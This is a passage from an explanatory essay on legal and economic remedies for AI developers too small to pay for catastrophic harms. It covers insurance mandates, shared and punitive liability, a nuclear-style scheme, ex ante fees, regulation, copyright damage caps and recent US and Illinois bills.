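No study appears to have measured whether AI developers take more care as they have more to lose. Under Shavell's model, Anthropic's incentive to prevent large accidents should have grown with its value. But over the same 21 months, its AI models also became much more capable, and its competitors and the law changed. Even if its safety spending rose sharply, it would be hard to tell how much of the increase came from having more to lose.

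## What would make liability work when the developer cannot pay?

In the earlier example, a $2 billion precaution would halve a 1% chance of a $1,000 billion disaster. On average, it would save society $5 billion but save a developer worth $60 billion only $300 million. Reformers have proposed several ways to make such a developer take the precaution. Other proposals would limit what developers owe, either because some claims far exceed the harm done or because lawmakers want to protect the industry.

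### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A government can bar companies from a dangerous activity unless they could pay for an accident. An asset requirement excludes any company that owns less than a set sum. An insurance requirement lets poorer companies in if they buy enough coverage to make up the difference. Businesses that transport hazardous waste often face such rules, as Shavell noted in 2005.

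In one of his examples of how an asset requirement can go wrong, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, so its expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of the people who want to do it would gain 5, and the rest would gain 15. Only those who would gain 15 should go ahead. But anyone with assets below 50 expects to pay less than 5, and so goes ahead even for a gain of 5.

Requiring assets of 50 stops them, but it also excludes someone who would gain 15 and owns only 30, even though that person's activity does more good than harm. Compulsory insurance works better here because full coverage costs 10, which anyone with assets of 10 can afford, and only people who gain 15 will want to pay it. Shavell finds that the best asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm, because an asset requirement excludes some people who ought to take part.

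An AI start-up could be in the same position. Suppose it is worth $1 billion, and its model would earn $500 million but has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, so the model is worth releasing. Any asset requirement above $1 billion would block the release, but the start-up could pay a fair insurance premium of $100 million and still profit. A company can also borrow against future profits to pay the premium, which makes compulsory insurance more suitable for companies than for individuals.

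The advantage depends on whether insurers can see how careful their customers are. In another of Shavell's examples, a precaution costs 2.49 and cuts the chance of a harm of 100 from 15% to 10%. Someone with assets of 50 takes it because it reduces their expected loss by 2.5. If the law makes them buy about 41 of coverage, they have about 46 left to lose after paying the premium. The precaution then reduces their expected loss by only 2.3, so they drop it. An asset requirement would have left their motive to take the precaution unchanged.

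For AI catastrophes, the main obstacle is that insurers can probably cover any one company for only about $20 billion, which is far too little to make the $2 billion precaution worthwhile for a developer worth $60 billion. Requiring developers to hold $400 billion in assets would be enough, but only a few of the largest companies could meet that requirement, and mostly with paper wealth.

Smaller requirements could still help with smaller accidents. The Texas drilling bonds covered a fraction of cleanup costs but still drove out many careless operators. A similar rule might work for start-ups that sell medical or financial chatbots, because insurers could afford to cover their accidents.

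### Making richer companies or shareholders pay

The law could also extend liability to someone with more money, such as a parent company, a lender or a major supplier (vicarious liability). If the richer party can see how careful the developer is, it will insist on precautions before it lends or supplies anything. For example, a cloud company that had to pay for disasters its customers caused would want to know what they were training.

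If the richer party can't see what precautions the developer takes, it can only charge for the risk. Shavell points out that this charge leaves the developer with less to lose, which weakens its motive to be careful. Other economists have warned that the richer party might reduce its capital to limit what it could owe.

Hansmann and Kraakman's 1991 proposal would make shareholders pay what the company cannot. If a company worth $60 billion owed $200 billion, its shareholders would owe the remaining $140 billion in proportion to their holdings, so someone with 1% of the shares would owe $1.4 billion. To keep shareholders from avoiding the debt by selling their shares to someone with no money, the proposal would fix who owes it as soon as managers know that large claims are likely. Collecting from millions of shareholders, many of them abroad, would still be hard.

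### Weil's punitive damages for warning accidents

Gabriel Weil proposes awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that a developer can pay for. If an accident shows that the developer also risked a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that condition.

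Suppose a developer worth $60 billion releases an AI agent with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $6 million. The agent also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, such as spreading to other companies' computers and doing $100 million of damage. Because the smaller accident happens only one time in ten, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages after it to make the developer bear the full $1 billion, an amount the developer could pay.

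A developer might respond by preventing only the smaller accident. The table compares three precautions that cost $300 million each.

| What the precaution does | Average saving to society | Average saving to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of both accidents | $505 million | $508 million |
| Halves the chance of the smaller accident only | $5 million | $505 million |
| Halves the chance of the disaster only | $500 million | $3 million |

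Without the punitive damages, the developer would take none of these precautions. The damages give it reason to take the first, as Weil intends, but almost as much reason to take the second, which is nearly useless and also hides the warning. They give it no reason to take the third.

Weil proposes that courts award the largest damages for accidents whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely. This would work if courts could identify those accidents. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that smaller accidents that reliably indicate a catastrophic risk are easy to find. He also expects courts' estimates of the risk to be improvised and to vary widely.

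The proposal can still work if jury awards vary. If juries were equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion, the average would still be $10 billion, and owners who care about averages would respond as they would to a certain award of $10 billion. Awards that were consistently too high or too low would do more damage, and nobody could discover the error by counting disasters. Trout adds that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. If spending $100 million on lawyers halved the expected punitive damages, it would save the developer $500 million, as much as the best precaution in the table.

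The Constitution may also prohibit such awards. An award of $10 billion for $100 million of damage would be 100 times the damage, far above the ratio the Supreme Court normally allows. However, in 1993 the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. Such awards would be on firmer legal ground if a statute authorised them than if a judge invented them. Weil has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026).

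### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman proposes that when an AI developer goes bankrupt, its rivals pay the damages it can't. The idea comes from state insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers cover a failed insurer's customers. Each AI company's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, model size and revenue.

Suppose a developer worth $60 billion has a 1% chance of causing $300 billion of harm, and a $1 billion precaution would halve that chance. If the harm occurred, four rivals would share the $240 billion that the developer could not pay.

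| Company | Payment after the disaster | Average gain from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | $60 billion | $300 million |
| Rival with a 40% share | $96 billion | $480 million |
| Rival with a 30% share | $72 billion | $360 million |
| Rival with a 20% share | $48 billion | $240 million |
| Rival with a 10% share | $24 billion | $120 million |
| Total | $300 billion | $1.5 billion |

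Without shared liability, the developer does not take the precaution, because it would spend $1 billion to gain $300 million. If the five companies share liability, their combined gain is more than the precaution costs. Friedman expects them to monitor each other, share safety tools, agree on common standards and perhaps form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done.

Each rival would prefer the others to pay, however. The developer would need another $700 million to make the precaution worthwhile, and no single rival gains that much. Five companies can negotiate more easily than 500, so free-riding may not prevent a deal. But a rival might win the failed developer's customers, which would offset some of the rival's own losses. Companies that fear industrial espionage will also be reluctant to let competitors inspect their unreleased models.

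Agreements between competitors can also harm customers, because companies that meet to agree on safety tests could use the meetings to delay products, raise prices or set standards that newcomers can't afford to meet. Friedman thinks courts would probably allow genuine safety agreements under the usual antitrust test, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. To remove doubt, he would add an explicit exemption to the statute. The exemption would need to be narrow, because a broad one would also protect the agreements most likely to harm customers.

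Another worry is that a developer will take less care if its rivals share the cost. Friedman's simplest solution makes the developer exhaust its own money first, so that it has as much to lose as it does now. He hesitates to require this in every case, because the failed company might be close to an important safety breakthrough, or a less scrupulous company might buy its technology and hire its staff. Any developer in trouble could make the same claims, so an exception on these grounds would be easy to abuse. Alternatively, he suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer must repay.

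Shared liability works best for harms that would ruin one company but not the whole industry. It could not cover a disaster as costly as COVID-19, especially if the rivals' share prices fell too. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme also does nothing if courts rarely hold the first developer liable.

### The nuclear model

The United States has a liability system designed for rare nuclear disasters. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of each large reactor must buy the most insurance available and promise to help pay for accidents at other reactors.

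| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | A pool of private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all large reactors, after an accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion in total |
| Above that | Nobody automatically | Congress has promised to consider what more to do |

Owners can spread their second-layer payments over several years, at no more than about $25 million per reactor each year. After a serious release of radiation, an owner must give up most defences based on lack of fault, so liability is in effect strict. The same insurance covers whoever is liable, including the plant's suppliers. In 2024 Congress extended the act to 2065.

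No American accident has reached the second layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable for them up to a cap and would have to carry insurance. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could not sue the businesses that use the model. Trout argues that developers are usually the ones who can prevent such accidents at the lowest cost, especially as AI systems act more independently. The drawback is that a business that deployed a model recklessly would escape liability for the worst results.

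Trout expects insurers to pool their money and act partly as regulators, as nuclear insurers do when they send engineers to inspect plants. He also points to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry polices itself. The institute once got a utility's top executives removed by showing the utility's board and the federal regulator warnings the utility had ignored. But nuclear plants do not compete the way AI developers do, so their owners have had little to lose by sharing what they learn.

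Critics usually object that a liability cap is a subsidy. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1,000 billion of harm and the law caps its liability at $200 billion, a fair premium is $2 billion a year, but the expected harm is $10 billion a year. Victims or taxpayers bear the other $8 billion. For nuclear power, the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth about $600,000 a year per reactor, which is less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Such estimates depend heavily on a guess about how likely a very large accident is.

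Trout replies that a company's liability is already capped at the value of everything it owns. A legal cap above that amount, with compulsory insurance, would make it pay more than it does now. Japan's experience supports his point. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but the owner of the Fukushima plant could not pay for the 2011 accident, and the government had to provide the money and take control of the company.

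This reply works only for developers worth less than the cap. The table shows what the $2 billion precaution would be worth to two developers if the insurer checked their precautions. It excludes any other loss of business.

| Developer's value | No cap and no insurance | $200 billion cap, fully insured |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $0.3 billion | $1 billion |
| $1,580 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |

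The cap makes the smaller developer more careful, but not enough to take the precaution. It makes the larger developer, worth as much as Anthropic was in early December 2026, stop taking the precaution. Trout says the cap should be well above what developers could pay, and suggests that raising it far beyond $200 billion would reduce activity without increasing care. That figure was more plausible in 2024, when the leading start-ups were worth far less. A cap suited to today's companies would have to be much higher, and the market could insure only a small part of it.

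A second layer like the nuclear one could supply more money. If five developers each promised to pay $30 billion after an accident, the total with $20 billion of commercial insurance would be $170 billion. But each developer would be promising about 180 times what a reactor owner promises for one reactor, because only five developers would share the cost.

### Charging developers before anything happens

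For risks that nobody can insure, Trout proposes that the government act as insurer and charge developers in advance. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run, based on the expected harm. If experts put the chance of the $1,000 billion disaster at 1%, the fee would be $10 billion. The $2 billion precaution would cut the fee to $5 billion, so a developer that could pay the fee would take the precaution even if the company was worth far less than the possible harm. This avoids the judgment-proof problem because the developer pays while it still has money.

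This approach depends on estimating the risk. Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own, and pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict what others will say. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if 40% of respondents say a disaster has at least a 1% chance, but they expected only 20% to say so, that answer earns a bonus. In theory, people earn the most by answering honestly, provided they expect most others to do so too.

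Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, because that would lower their fees. Trout would have independent experts far outnumber them, and would perhaps ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. He would also fine collusion and reward whistleblowers.

The survey rewards honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong. A car insurer that sets its prices badly soon learns from the number of crashes, but errors in a survey about disasters that have never happened may never be corrected. The fee is also very sensitive to differences between small probabilities. If human extinction counts as a loss of $100 quadrillion, as in the earlier estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of it would add $100 billion to the fee, while a one-in-a-billion chance would add $100 million. Few experts would know which probability is closer to the truth, yet the higher fee would amount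 to a ban for most developers.

Another weakness of a flat fee based on computing power is that it would not reward safety. Trout identifies this problem in the nuclear system, where the government charged reactor owners according to their plants' maximum power, so they could not lower the fee by running a plant more safely. Trout also wants the AI fee to depend on computing power, so it would reward care only if the survey assessed each developer's precautions separately.

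Politicians might also keep the fees too low. For decades, the federal flood insurance programme charged many homeowners less than their risk justified, and it has had to borrow more than $20 billion from the Treasury. Trout responds to doubts about government insurance by arguing that the government already provides it for free, because it could not credibly refuse to help victims after a disaster. A fee would at least make developers pay for some of that protection.

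Trout would return the money to the industry through a fund for safety research. The government would add to developers' contributions by a formula that favours projects with many supporters. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million, but it would add nothing if one developer gave the whole $4 million. The formula would encourage research that helps everyone, which no single developer has enough reason to fund.

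### Regulation before harm

The government can also require precautions directly. In a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell compared this kind of regulation with liability. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about their own risks, and it costs less to run because courts act only after an accident. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm, or when victims would probably never sue.

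A possible AI catastrophe fits both of the conditions that favour regulation. Suppose a regulator can block a release worth $5 billion to a developer unless the developer takes the $2 billion precaution. The developer will take the precaution whether the company is worth $60 billion or $1,000 billion, because it would lose the $5 billion immediately if it refused. This works without anyone having to prove who caused a disaster, and even if no court would survive one.

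But developers know far more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability over regulation. Friedman adds that the technology changes faster than the rules. A law that covered only models above a certain size could miss smaller models that later became just as dangerous. A regulator could also demand an expensive precaution that does not work.

Shavell therefore thought it best to use regulation and liability together. Rules can set a minimum that even the poorest company must meet, and the threat of lawsuits can lead companies to do more where they know of dangers the regulator has missed. For this reason he opposed treating compliance with the rules as a complete defence in court.

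In July 2026, Illinois adopted a modest form of regulation, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first state law to require large developers to hire independent auditors every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement starts in 2028, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A $3 million penalty would hardly deter a developer that could save $2 billion by skipping a precaution. The audits may matter more, because a bad report could alarm customers and help victims prove negligence.

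In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would go further and let the federal government block the release of models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Developers could challenge a decision in federal court. The bill would also require them to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

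### Capping damages that multiply

Damages for copied books raise the opposite problem, because the total can far exceed the harm. The Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to explain the cost of credit, limits statutory damages in a class action to $1 million or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. Copyright law has no similar cap.

Supporters of caps argue that legislators never meant courts to multiply minimum awards by hundreds of thousands. Copyright owners can answer that large-scale copying should cost more. Each kind of cap would have given a very different result in *Bartz*.

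| Cap | Maximum total | Per listed book |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, as in the lending law | $1 million | $2 |
| 1% of a $60 billion company's value | $600 million | about $1,240 |
| 40 times the price of a $20 book | $386 million | $800 |

The fixed cap would make piracy cheaper than buying the books. A cap based on a company's wealth would let a start-up worth $10 million copy the whole library for $100,000, which would encourage pirates to use shell companies. A multiple of the price seems best, because it grows with the amount of copying and allows for pirates who escape detection, but someone would have to choose the multiple.

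A cap on copyright damages might improve AI safety. A developer that may lose everything in a copyright case has less incentive to prevent a separate disaster. A cap low enough for the developer to survive the case would restore most of that incentive and leave more money for injured people. A cap on damages for the injuries themselves would not have these benefits.

New York generally bars class actions for statutory minimum damages unless the statute that sets the damages allows them. The Supreme Court held in 2010 that this rule does not bind federal courts, where most large copyright cases must be filed.

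### Bills that would shield developers from injury claims

Some bills would protect developers from lawsuits if they met certain safety duties. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced one in the U.S. Senate, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act. It would shield developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to serve clients, provided the developers publish information about how the systems work. The professionals would remain responsible for checking the output. According to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis said the bill would create predictable standards and was not blanket immunity.

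The bill would put responsibility on people who often can't fix the problem. Suppose a fault in a medical model would do $20,000 of harm to each of 10,000 patients, or $200 million in total, and the developer could correct it for $50 million. A developer shielded from liability would have little financial reason to correct the fault, and a doctor who saw one of those patients couldn't correct it. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

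In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which went much further. It would shield the developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

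Such a shield removes liability once the harm becomes severe. If a careless developer's model killed 99 people and courts awarded $2 million for each, the developer would owe $198 million. If it killed 100, the developer would owe nothing. A developer that expected an accident near the threshold could therefore owe less if more people died.

OpenAI testified in favour of the bill. A spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed it, objecting to a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", as Munis reported. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent is not the usual test for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities and would be very hard to prove. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total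 protection in return for very little.

OpenAI changed its position in May. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the shield. She said it had backed the bill for other reasons and that some people had mistaken its silence on liability for approval, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Her explanation is hard to accept, because the shield was the bill's central provision and the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

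When PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) described SB 3444, the bill was before the Illinois senate's committee on AI and social media, with a deadline of April 24. OpenAI and Anthropic both later endorsed SB 315, the audit law that Illinois enacted in July. By endorsing it, both companies accepted outside audits, which cost them far less than full liability for a catastrophe might.

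Other bills would make it easier to sue. Illinois's H.B. 5044 would treat chatbots as products and hold their providers strictly liable for the harm they cause. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that wrote the model bill behind it, testified in its favour in May. In Congress, a House Democrat has proposed a draft to help people harmed by AI sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither proposal would give a developer more money to pay damages, so they would help most where the developer can pay but victims now struggle to win.

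A federal law could also limit liability indirectly, by overriding state law. The Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would do so for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Most injury claims rest on state tort law, so the effect on liability would depend on the override's wording. An override limited to state rules on testing and reporting would leave those claims intact, while a broader one could remove many of them even if it never mentioned a liability shield.

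Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. They plan to introduce bills from January that would require independent testing of advanced models and may also clarify when AI companies are liable for harm (EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026)).
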